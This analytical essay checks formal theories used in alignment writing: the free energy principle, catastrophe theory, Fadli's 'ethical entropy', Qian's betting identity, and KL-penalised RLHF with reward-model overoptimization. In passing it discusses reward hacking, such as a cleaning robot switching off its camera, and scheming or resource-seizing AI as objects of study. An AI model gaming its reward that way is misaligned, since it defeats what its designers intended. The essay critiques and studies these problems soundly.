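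An earlier experiment, DishBrain, connected human or rodent neurons to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. Its designers reasoned that neurons act to make their input predictable, so they had the electrodes deliver regular stimulation after a hit and irregular stimulation after a miss. They reported apparent learning within five minutes. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a post on an alignment forum, cites the result in the principle's favour. One reader of the post thought the cultures did only very slightly better than the comparison groups, and saw no way to rule out reinforcement learning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. An experiment could support active inference over reinforcement learning only if the two predicted different behaviour.

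### Three uses in writing on alignment

The post was answering the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes accepts that the human cortex learns to predict what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. He considers this uncontroversial among neuroscientists, including those with no interest in free energy. For example, someone who expects a falling ball to bounce, and sees it stop dead, will expect something different next time. But Byrnes has found every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without the principle. This is the removal test, and the ball example passes because explaining it requires neither a steady state nor a blanket.

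Byrnes also separates wanting something from expecting it. A prisoner can want to be free tomorrow while being certain of staying in prison. Active inference represents the wish as a high prior probability of being free, which a reader has to distinguish from the prisoner's forecast. The distinction matters for alignment because it is useful for an AI system to predict a disaster accurately but dangerous for it to aim at one.

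*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* says that none of Byrnes's arguments is both valid and strong. It predicts that active inference will fail as a general theory of agency, but defends it as useful in the way Newtonian mechanics still is. This defends active inference as a modelling method, which people can assess by comparing its models with simpler ones.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives free energy a larger role. Training can make an AI system behave well, but Kiefer doubts that it gives the system values of its own, which "deep" alignment would require. On this account, living things have such values because random fluctuations in their own matter drive their actions. Kiefer also equates a living thing's physical free energy with the variational free energy of its beliefs, apart from units. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations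 to run code correctly, so Kiefer concludes that the agents it simulates lack real motivation. Kiefer argues that this predicts reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess.

Kiefer says that identifying variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy is a strong commitment about how a system represents probabilities. The same Bayesian calculation has the same variational free energy on an old chip as on a new one, even if the old chip gives off more heat. So Kiefer is right that the two quantities differ in digital machines. But this doesn't show that desire requires them to be identical, and neither does Friston's derivation.

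The explanation of reward hacking doesn't need thermodynamics either. The robot switches off its camera because its reward depends on what the camera registers, and this would still be true if its circuits were noisy. Kiefer grants that people do something similar when they take drugs. Researchers could compare the explanations by training two otherwise identical agents, one with random numbers from software and one with physical noise from the hardware, and counting how often each hacks its reward. Kiefer mentions hardware noise as a first step towards the right kind of machine. If the hardware noise made no difference, Kiefer could still answer that in living things the noise pervades the whole system.

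Kiefer takes the thermodynamic account of motivation as a reason to doubt that present-day AI systems will develop by themselves into successful schemers. Without that account, this doubt loses its support. Other parts of the essay don't depend on it, such as the warning that good behaviour reveals little about a system's motives, and the suggestion that a machine that keeps the number of paperclips steady is less threatening than one that always tries to make more. A digital system could also cause harm without having desires in Kiefer's sense. Kiefer describes how one could learn to seize resources merely to make its inputs easier to predict.

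Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that people who observe the same events reach different conclusions because nobody can retain everything they observe, so each person keeps a summary good enough for the questions they care about. A farmer might keep the average height of a river over a month, and an engineer its highest level. Both figures are correct, but neither person can work out the other's figure from their own. Takahashi wants AI systems to translate between such summaries and make clear what the translation loses. Alignment in this sense means that those who hold different views of the world can use each other's views, even where they still disagree.

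The river example depends only on a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to a given question. Takahashi gives the formula for variational free energy alongside those of five other theories, but states that the framework neither replaces nor extends the free energy principle. An error in Friston's derivation would therefore not affect the framework. Takahashi's main empirical claim is that people with different ways of seeing things detect errors that any single way would miss. Researchers could test this without calculating a free energy, by giving mixed and uniform groups the same accident reports and counting the hazards each group finds.

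## Check that the variables are measured, from catastrophe theory to ethical entropy

An observation can contradict a claim only if we can measure the claim's variables without assuming the claim is true. In the 1970s, mathematicians applied a sound theorem about sudden change to dogs, wars, stock markets and prisons, and critics attacked how they chose and measured their variables. A recent "second law" for AI has the same weakness.

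### The cusp

The French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle at a low point of some function, called a potential, as a marble settles in a hollow. If the ground slowly changes shape, the hollow can disappear, and the marble suddenly rolls into another. Poston and Woodcock write in *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* that Thom showed that when at most four quantities control the potential, such jumps come in only seven types, not counting those that a slight disturbance would change into another type. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the subject catastrophe theory and did much to publicise it.

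Most applications used one of the two simplest types. One of these, the cusp, has a state variable x and two controls, a and b. Its standard potential is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

The system rests where the slope of V is zero, so x³ − bx − a = 0. If b is zero or negative, V has a single low point, which moves smoothly as a changes. If b is positive, V has two low points when 27a² is less than 4b³, and the system can be in either of them. With b = 3, V has two low points when a is between −2 and 2.

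| a | Low points of V | x while a is rising | x while a is falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 and 1.53 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 1 | −1.53 and 1.88 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

As a rises past 2, the lower hollow vanishes and x jumps from −1 to 2. When a falls again, x stays high until a passes −2, and then drops from 1 to −2. So the state depends on the system's history as well as the current values of the controls.

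Zeeman's 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, describes a machine that behaves this way. A cardboard disc turns on a pivot, and two rubber bands are attached near its rim. The far end of one band is fixed to a board, and a person moves the far end of the other. The disc usually turns smoothly, but at certain positions it swings suddenly to the other side. Here V is the energy stored in the stretched rubber, and the controls are the two coordinates of the free end, which anyone can measure with a ruler.

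The same article applies the cusp to an angry, frightened dog. Its controls are rage, judged by how far the dog opens its mouth, and fear, judged by how far it flattens its ears. Zeeman replaces low energy with high likelihood: a dog that is both angry and afraid will probably attack or flee, and is least likely to do anything in between. The model predicts that an attacking dog that becomes steadily more frightened will suddenly run away. This requires the dog to keep attacking until attack is no longer a peak of likelihood, even if flight has already become more likely. The cardboard disc stays put in such cases because it would need energy to get over the ridge between two hollows, but whether anything similar keeps a dog attacking is a separate question.

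Another of Zeeman's examples has controls that are easier to measure. Some tropical fish defend a nest on a coral reef, and the controls are the size of the intruder and the distance from the nest. If the cusp model is right, a fish fleeing towards its nest should turn to fight closer to the nest than the point where a fish chasing an intruder gives up. A diver could test this prediction by measuring both distances.

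### Disturbances at Gartree Prison

On 26 November 1972 thirteen prisoners tried to escape from Gartree Prison in England, and five got through the fences before staff caught them. The Home Secretary told Parliament the next day that three fires had broken out and that violence had spread from one wing to a second (Hansard, 1972). Zeeman and four co-authors developed a model of institutional disturbances using Gartree in 1972 as the case.

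Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes how the modellers measured their two control variables. They measured "alienation" as punishment plus segregation, and "tension" as sickness plus governor's applications plus welfare visits. They then plotted the data and read two cusp surfaces into the scattered points.

A clerk could count all these things, but the totals may not measure tension or alienation. A flu outbreak would raise the "tension" score even in a contented prison. The score also depends on giving each item equal weight. A week with 30 cases of sickness, 10 applications and 5 visits scores 45, and a week with 10 cases, 25 applications and 5 visits scores 40. If applications count double, the scores become 55 and 65, which makes the second week the tenser one. A modeller who can choose the weights after seeing when the trouble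 happened can probably find some that make the score rise beforehand.

The "alienation" score will also tend to rise with disorder whether or not alienation causes it, because staff punish and segregate prisoners for causing trouble. Testing the model would require a measure of alienation that doesn't count the authorities' response to disorder, such as a regular anonymous survey.

### The critics and the uses that survived

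The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler led the criticism of these applications. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) took a model of war as its main example and concluded that such models only restate the fact that sudden changes occur. This criticism amounts to the removal test. A prison officer could have written "Prisoners who are tense and alienated may riot without much warning" without using the cusp.

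They also objected that Thom's theorem requires a potential, and nobody had identified anything that a prison minimises. With a single state variable x, a modeller can always construct a potential V by taking minus the integral of f(x), the rate at which x changes, but this gives no independent way to measure V. With two or more variables, a potential may not exist. For example, foxes multiply when rabbits are plentiful, and rabbits then decline because foxes are plentiful, so the two populations can cycle. A potential rules out such a cycle, because a system that keeps lowering its potential cannot return to where it began.

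Their broadest objection was that one can fit a surface to any set of points, so a good fit in one region never confirms the shape as a whole. Rosser replies that this would rule out statistical tests of every curved relationship, and that catastrophe models can face the same tests as other nonlinear models. That is a fair reply to the general objection, but it doesn't defend the Gartree study, and Rosser accepts most of the criticism of that study. Researchers later developed methods for fitting a cusp to data, though one specialist warned that a popular method has so many adjustable numbers that it tends to find cusps that aren't there. A stricter test of the prison model would be to fit the weights and the surface to Gartree's records, then use them unchanged to predict the dates of disturbances at another prison.

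The critics also made mistakes. Zeeman had modelled a stock market with two kinds of trader, those who buy shares priced below their real value and those who buy shares that are rising. In his model, prices can crash when the trend-followers dominate. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the trend-followers did not have rational expectations. Rosser calls this argument silly in retrospect. After American shares fell by 22% in one day in October 1987, models with mixed types of trader became common in finance, and economists began to cite Zeeman's model again.

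In 1983 Thom accepted the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, as "in essence well founded". He still defended the theory as a way to understand and classify similar situations without making numerical predictions. Classification can be useful, but Zeeman had hoped the theory would do more, by giving the inexact sciences a mathematical language.

Even Sussmann and Zahler accepted uses in structural mechanics, where a modeller can derive the potential from physical laws. A simple example is a steel ruler pressed from both ends. Engineers calculate the load at which a thin strut buckles as π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length. For a ruler 30 centimetres long, 25 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre thick, with ends that are free to turn, the load is about 46 newtons, roughly the weight of 4.7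 kilograms. Once the ruler has bowed to one side, a sideways push makes it snap to the other. Near the point of buckling, the sideways push corresponds to a and the load beyond 46 newtons to b. Anyone can test the calculation by pressing the ruler down on a kitchen scale.

Rosser also notes that urban, regional and ecological economists stayed more open to catastrophe theory than most other economists. Shallow lakes show why the theory suits ecology. As fertiliser washes in, a clear lake can suddenly turn murky, and it may clear again only when nutrients fall well below the level at which it turned. Ecologists can measure phosphorus and water clarity separately, and can look for the two thresholds without assuming they exist.

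### A second law for AI

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, proposes that the "ethical entropy" of an AI system rises by itself unless people keep doing "alignment work" against it. Fadli lists the goals a system might pursue, gives each a probability, and takes the Shannon entropy S of that distribution in nats. The entropy then changes according to

dS/dt = σ − γ

where σ is the rate at which the system produces entropy and γ is the rate of alignment work.

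Fadli describes S as a measure of divergence from the intended goals, but its value doesn't depend on which goals those are. A system with a 90% chance of pursuing the intended goal and a 10% chance of pursuing a harmful one has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and so does a system with the two probabilities exchanged. S therefore measures how undecided a system is between goals, not how bad its goals are. Fadli does add that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the one remaining goal is the intended one.

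The theorem is that S never falls without corrective feedback in systems trained by stochastic gradient descent. In this kind of training, a program repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on small random samples of data. In the main text, Fadli sketches two contributions to the change in entropy, one from the direction of training and one from its random noise, and takes the noise to raise entropy on average. Fadli includes both in σ and assumes that σ is zero or more. Setting γ to zero then gives the theorem immediately, so the proof depends entirely on σ never being negative.

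Noise can lower entropy. If it moves the 90% system to 80% or 100% with equal chances, the entropy becomes either 0.50 or zero nats, for an average of 0.25, which is below the original 0.33. Fadli's noise acts on the weights, so whether it raises or lowers entropy depends on how the weights determine the probabilities. A system that is equally likely to pursue every goal already has the largest possible entropy, so any change to those probabilities lowers it.

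Fadli also argues from volume that a random search will drift towards misaligned settings of the weights, because they vastly outnumber aligned ones. Like the counting argument about scheming, this doesn't establish how likely training is to produce each kind of setting.

### What the simulation simulated

To support the theory, Fadli reports a simulation of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats over 10,000 steps without alignment work, but fell to zero with alignment work of 20.4. The difference is highly statistically significant.

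The experiment used a program to add up the changes given by the equation for dS/dt, without running a language model. The 7 billion was a number in a formula. Since σ was positive by assumption, the entropy had to rise when γ was zero. The statistical test confirms that two settings of the equation give different answers, but it provides no evidence about any real network.

The simulation is also hard to reconcile with the formula it was meant to confirm. According to Fadli, alignment is stable only if γ exceeds (λ/2) ln N, where N is the number of parameters and λ measures how sensitive the system is to changes in them. For 7 billion parameters and λ = 1.2, this threshold is 13.6. But in the equation, entropy stops rising when γ equals σ. Each step lasted 0.01 units of time, so the run lasted 100 units and entropy rose by about 0.014 nats per unit. Alignment work of 0.014, a thousandth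 of the formula's threshold, would have cancelled that rise.

Fadli calls the simulation a simplified abstraction and recommends measuring the entropy of real models.

### What the follow-up measured

A month later, Fadli (2025) set out to do this in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*. Human annotators sorted 1,500 answers from language models into five categories: appropriate help, help that goes against the user's values or constraints, appropriate refusal, needless refusal, and irrelevant answers. Fadli trained a small language model to sort answers the same way, and it sorted 94.2% of a validation set correctly. Four families of models answered 100 prompts, half from a test of truthfulness and half from a collection of harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, and Fadli calculated the ethical entropy for that prompt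 from the spread of the model's answers over the five categories.

Models with less alignment training ended with an average entropy of 0.70 nats, compared with 0.12 for models with more. Fadli reports that entropy rose by about 0.013 nats per interaction in the first group and hardly changed in the second, and infers that alignment training does 0.012 to 0.013 nats of corrective work per step.

This is a real advance on the simulation, because the categories are explicit and other people can check the labels. But Shannon's formula ignores what the labels mean:

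| 100 answers to one prompt | Ethical entropy (nats) | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| All appropriate help | 0 | 100% |
| All harmful help | 0 | 0% |
| Half appropriate help, half appropriate refusal | 0.69 | 100% |
| 90 appropriate help, 10 harmful help | 0.33 | 90% |
| 10 appropriate refusal, 90 harmful help | 0.33 | 10% |

On a borderline question, a model that always gives harmful help gets a perfect score, while one that sometimes helps safely and sometimes politely declines scores almost the same as the average less-aligned model in the study.

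The entropy also depends on the list of categories. When Fadli tried three categories instead of five, the entropies were 0.15 to 0.22 nats lower. Fadli suggests that regulators set a maximum of 0.2 nats, so changing the categories could shift a model's score by about as much as the entire limit.

The reported rise over time is less well supported than the difference between models. In the methods section, Fadli states that for the less-aligned models "we assumed a constant rate of entropy production" and negligible alignment work over 1,000 simulated interactions. The reported rate also can't have held for all 1,000. At 0.013 nats per step, entropy would rise by 13 nats, but the entropy of five categories can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A final value of 0.70 nats implies an average rise of at most 0.0007 nats per step, about a nineteenth of the reported rate. In a separate simulated conversation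 in the same study, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, also about 0.0007 nats per step.

In any case, it is unclear what would drive a steady rise. The theorem is about noise in training, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions. The earlier text in a long conversation can change how a model behaves, but that effect would need a separate theory.

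The comparisons between models are also uneven. Fadli used publicly released versions from before and after alignment training only for Llama 3. For Claude and Gemini, Fadli used older or less safety-optimised models in place of the untrained version. Those models had already been through alignment training, so it is odd that their entropy supposedly rose as fast as that of a model without it.

### Whether a fall would have counted against the law

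Fadli calculates alignment work as γ = σ − dS/dt, so the equation balances whatever the entropy does. With σ at 0.013, γ would have been 0.008 if a tuned model's entropy had risen by 0.005 nats per step, and 0.018 if it had fallen by 0.005. Even a fall in a "base" model's entropy could be attributed to alignment work left over from earlier training, just as the consultant with the growing company could always assume that somebody had put in unseen energy.

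To make the law testable, researchers would have to measure alignment work separately, for instance as the number of human judgements used in training. They could then give copies of one model different amounts of this training, give them all the same further training on an unrelated task, and record how their behaviour changed. If the copies with little alignment training drifted no faster than the rest, or became better behaved, that would be evidence against the law.

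The measured gap between 0.70 and 0.12 nats doesn't depend on the law. It suggests that alignment training makes a model's behaviour more uniform, as one would expect from training that rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others.

### What "entropy" adds to "drift"

Without the physics, the claim is that AI systems drift away from their intended goals unless people keep correcting them. This may well be true of systems that keep learning, and it's a good reason to keep testing them. Calling the drift "entropy" makes it sound inevitable, but the second law of thermodynamics doesn't support that, since its proofs concern physical systems that satisfy particular premises about motion. The word also leaves out the direction of the drift, because Shannon entropy doesn't distinguish a model that is getting worse from one that is getting better.

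The loss shows up in an alarm system that Fadli proposes for models in use. The system samples 50 answers to each new prompt and raises an alert if their entropy differs from that of the previous prompt's answers by more than 0.001 nats. If 45 answers are appropriate and 5 harmful, and the next sample has 46 and 4, the entropy drops by 0.046 nats, so the alarm goes off because there is one fewer harmful answer. If a model switched from giving only appropriate help to giving only harmful help, its entropy would be zero before and after, and the alarm would not go off. Counting unacceptable answers would catch the switch, and Fadli's classifier already provides that count.

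*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) also borrows from the second law, but more cautiously. It calls its version an engineering principle rather than a physical law, and warns that equating the two would create false expectations of precise measurement. "Engineering principle" is a fair label for a metaphor, but engineers who adopt the principle still need some measure of disorder to tell whether their countermeasures work.

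### An identity with stated limits

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, also announces a second law, but derives it from a betting problem in which every symbol has a definite meaning. An agent repeatedly divides its whole budget among the possible outcomes of some event, in proportion to its beliefs p. The real probabilities are q. The payouts are fixed by a baseline belief r, so a unit staked on an outcome returns 1/r if that outcome happens. The budget is then multiplied by p/r each round, and its average logarithmic growth is

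G = Σ q log(p/r) = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p)

The second form follows from writing p/r as (q/r) × (p/q) and taking logarithms. The first KL divergence is the most anyone could gain from knowing the real odds. The second, which Qian calls dissipation, is what the agent loses through errors in its beliefs.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four. The baseline is a half, so a winning bet pays double. An agent that believes heads has a probability of 0.9 puts 90% of its money on heads and 10% on tails. Its money is multiplied by 1.8 after heads and by 0.2 after tails, so its average growth is 0.75 × 0.848 − 0.25 × 2.322 = 0.056 bits per toss. This growth equals the 0.189 bits available minus the 0.133 lost to the error in the agent's model.

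| Believed chance of heads | Available (bits) | Lost to model error (bits) | Growth (bits) | $100 after three heads and a tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0 | $100 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 | $168.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.189 | 0.133 | 0.056 | $116.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.189 | 0.861 | −0.672 | $15.52 |

An agent that is nearly certain of heads does much worse than one that knows only the baseline, even though it is right that heads is more likely.

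The identity holds for any q, p and r for which the terms are finite, so no experiment could contradict it. Qian acknowledges that its core comes from John Kelly's 1956 work on the mathematics of betting with inside information. Like thermodynamics, the law includes a loss that can't be negative, but Qian is clear that it doesn't follow from statistical mechanics, because value depends on the agent's goal and the chosen baseline.

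"Second law" is still a loose name for the inequality D(q‖p) ≥ 0, because the physical law describes a change over time, whereas the inequality holds at each moment and doesn't predict any change. Qian adds that the loss shrinks steadily as an agent learns, but this is true only on average. An agent that already has the right odds for the coin will usually revise them after an unlucky run of tails, which increases its loss.

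### Tests on language models

Qian tested a consequence of the theory on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Let X be the correct answer and Y the model's choice. Someone who sees Y before betting on X can raise the growth rate of their money by at most the mutual information between X and Y. On the questions used to estimate how often each choice is right, the gain equals the mutual information by arithmetic, so Qian doesn't count this as evidence. Qian instead tested whether the two were still roughly equal on held-out questions.

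Qian fixed the thresholds for success before running a study with ten models and three kinds of question. In that study, growth on the new questions rose by 0.935 nats for each nat of mutual information. The figure was 0.953 when Qian added reasoning problems, step-by-step computations and programming tasks. Mutual information was closely related to accuracy, and less closely to model size. In an earlier test, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model was less accurate than a 7-billion-parameter one, and its choices carried less information.

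Unlike the results of Fadli's simulation, these results could have come out differently. They show that a model's pattern of mistakes on one set of questions carries over to similar questions, so someone who knows the pattern can bet well. This finding is useful but unsurprising. The tests of overconfidence show less. Qian reports that overconfident models lose value in every kind of task, but the models never stated their confidence. Qian constructed the confidence levels from the record of their answers, and the formula then implied heavy losses whenever an answer treated as certain was wrong.

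The theory's practical advantage over simpler measures is small so far. When Qian used it to choose a model for each query, it did better than a method that ignored the amount of computation. But it only matched a method that divided accuracy by computation, because both picked the same models.

Qian has withdrawn claims that failed. Early versions of the paper stated that the growth rates of several agents watching the same event can't add up to more than its entropy. An outside reviewer found a counterexample. If two gamblers both see how a fair coin lands before betting at even odds, each can double their money on every toss. Their growth rates add up to 2 bits per toss, but the coin's entropy is only 1 bit. The corrected bound applies to agents that pool their money and knowledge, although a passage late in the paper still refers to the old sum.

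Another claim concerned groups of agents with differing goals, in which agents whose goals bring in more resources gain influence while a supervisor pulls every agent back towards a target. Qian derived that the group settles at a distance from the target equal to the spread of its goals times the pull of the rewards, divided by the strength of the supervisor's control. Before testing this on a population of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, Qian fixed the smallest spread at which the formula could apply. In 72 runs, the agents' goals bunched together and the spread never reached that minimum. Qian then stopped using the formula to describe language models and kept it only as mathematics.

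### What the identity supports about alignment

Qian equates misalignment with dissipation and concludes that reducing one is the same as reducing the other. But the loss term D(q‖p) compares an agent's beliefs with the facts, and the identity has no term for the agent's goals. Giving a burglar more accurate beliefs about when a house is empty reduces dissipation, to zero if the beliefs are exact, but it also makes the burglaries more successful.

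The identity supports a narrower claim, that an agent wastes resources when its confidence doesn't match the real odds. This matters for safety when an AI system shares its user's goals but is overconfident, as a medical system might be when it recommends an operation. Elsewhere in the paper, Qian makes a distinction missing here, that beliefs can be corrected by checking them against the world, while there is no similar standard for correcting goals.

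Qian also recommends that people who manage groups of AI agents fix what the agents are rewarded for before they spend more on oversight. This advice rests on the retired formula, in which better incentives remove the pull away from the target while stronger control only resists it. In some of the Claude runs, reducing the reward for departing from the target aligned every group with it, and stronger control made no difference. Qian calls this observation exploratory because no prediction about it was registered in advance. The advice may still be sound, but testing it requires an experiment in which the agents keep different goals long enough to compare the two remedies.

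## Derive a prediction and test it, with divergence in training from human feedback

The last check is to derive a prediction from the formalism and test it. Alignment researchers have done this with KL divergence in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a language model into an assistant. People choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and it becomes less reliable on answers unlike those that people compared. A language model trained only for a high score can therefore end up writing high-scoring nonsense. To prevent this, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the trained model from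 the starting model. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

### The best model under the penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. The aim of training is to make this expression as large as possible:

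Σ π(y) r(y) − λ D(π‖π₀)

Apart from its sign, this is a free energy with temperature λ, in which answer y has the energy −r(y) − λ ln π₀(y). By the free energy identity, the best π is the Boltzmann distribution for those energies:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) over all answers. The rule has the same form as the one for rational inattention, except that the weights π₀ are fixed in advance.

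Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Penalty strength λ | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 28%, 38%, 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7%, 27%, 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.2%, 5%, 95% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

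Weakening the penalty increases both the reward and the divergence from the starting model. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability after training, however high its reward.

Suppose an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, including some wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so it also predicts that the ratio of right answers to accepted wrong ones should stay where it was in the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports experiments that agree with this. A strong penalty pulled the ratio back to its starting value, which was harmful in this case because training would otherwise have reduced this kind of cheating. Raising the penalty strength to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

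### An algorithm that comes from the formula

The formula can be solved for the reward:

r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z

This looks impractical, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round the problem by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Like most work on RLHF, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))). Only the difference in reward matters, and λ ln Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

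r(y₁) − r(y₂) = λ ln(π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − λ ln(π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

In the table's row for λ = 1, the probability of the answer with a reward of 2 rises from 10% to 34.3%, and that of the answer with a reward of 1 rises from 30% to 37.8%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.23 and 0.23. Their difference is 1, which equals the difference in reward and can be calculated without Z. A person should therefore prefer the answer with the higher reward 73.1% of the time.

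A program can therefore adjust the language model directly until the preferences implied by its probabilities match the choices people made, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues tested this method on controlling the sentiment of text, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it did at least as well as existing methods.

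Direct preference optimisation passes the removal test because without the identity we would have no reason to train on those logarithms. The derivation does not need the words "Boltzmann" and "temperature".

### Picking the best of n answers

Developers can also leave the network unchanged, draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Researchers commonly give the divergence of this procedure from the original model as

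ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16. To derive it, rank all possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank u of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the rank of the best of n has the density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, and the formula follows.

The derivation treats the ranks as continuous, as if no single answer had a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, and it is already close to that at n = 16, because the best of 16 samples is almost certain to be the better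 output. They also showed that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. At n = 16, the error is below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above 1 in 50,000. Most long answers meet that condition, but answers to a yes-or-no question don't.

Best-of-n sampling usually gives a different distribution from the Boltzmann formula. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies a case where the two match exactly, in which the probability of a reward no higher than r is an exponential function of r, up to some maximum reward.

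### The laws that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted

None of this predicts how good the answers are, since r is only the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between score and quality. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

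The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, two formulas fitted the curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. True reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak would be at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer.

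Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so true reward peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered less than they had expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

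Gao and colleagues found the laws by trying out formulas on data, not by deriving them from information theory. The law for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right close to the start. Divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it this way. At any given divergence, models trained with the divergence penalty had no better gold score than models trained without it, so the penalty acted only as a way of stopping early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

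### Later work on the fitted laws

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so the data support the square root more than the logarithm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, which is consistent with the single peak.

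The square root now has an explanation too, and it comes from the same identity as the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measure reward from its average. Then ln Z = σ²/(2λ²). The penalised objective can never exceed λ ln Z, so a model with divergence K can gain at most λK + σ²/(2λ). This holds for every positive λ, and the tightest limit comes from λ = σ/√(2K):

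gain ≤ σ√(2K)

For the best of 16 answers, K is 1.84 nats and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. The actual average for the best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves this limit for true reward and adds a second limit that depends on the amount of data. If the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, the gain in true reward is also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Increasing pM from a thousand to a million raises this second limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The practical advice is to let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

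To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to √M explained 80.3% and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%, so both fit much worse. A plain ln M explained 99.0%, and only the results for larger proxies distinguished it from √(ln M). The theory explains the rise and the ceiling in the gold score but not the fall, which is the part of the curve that worries people most. In its proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward.

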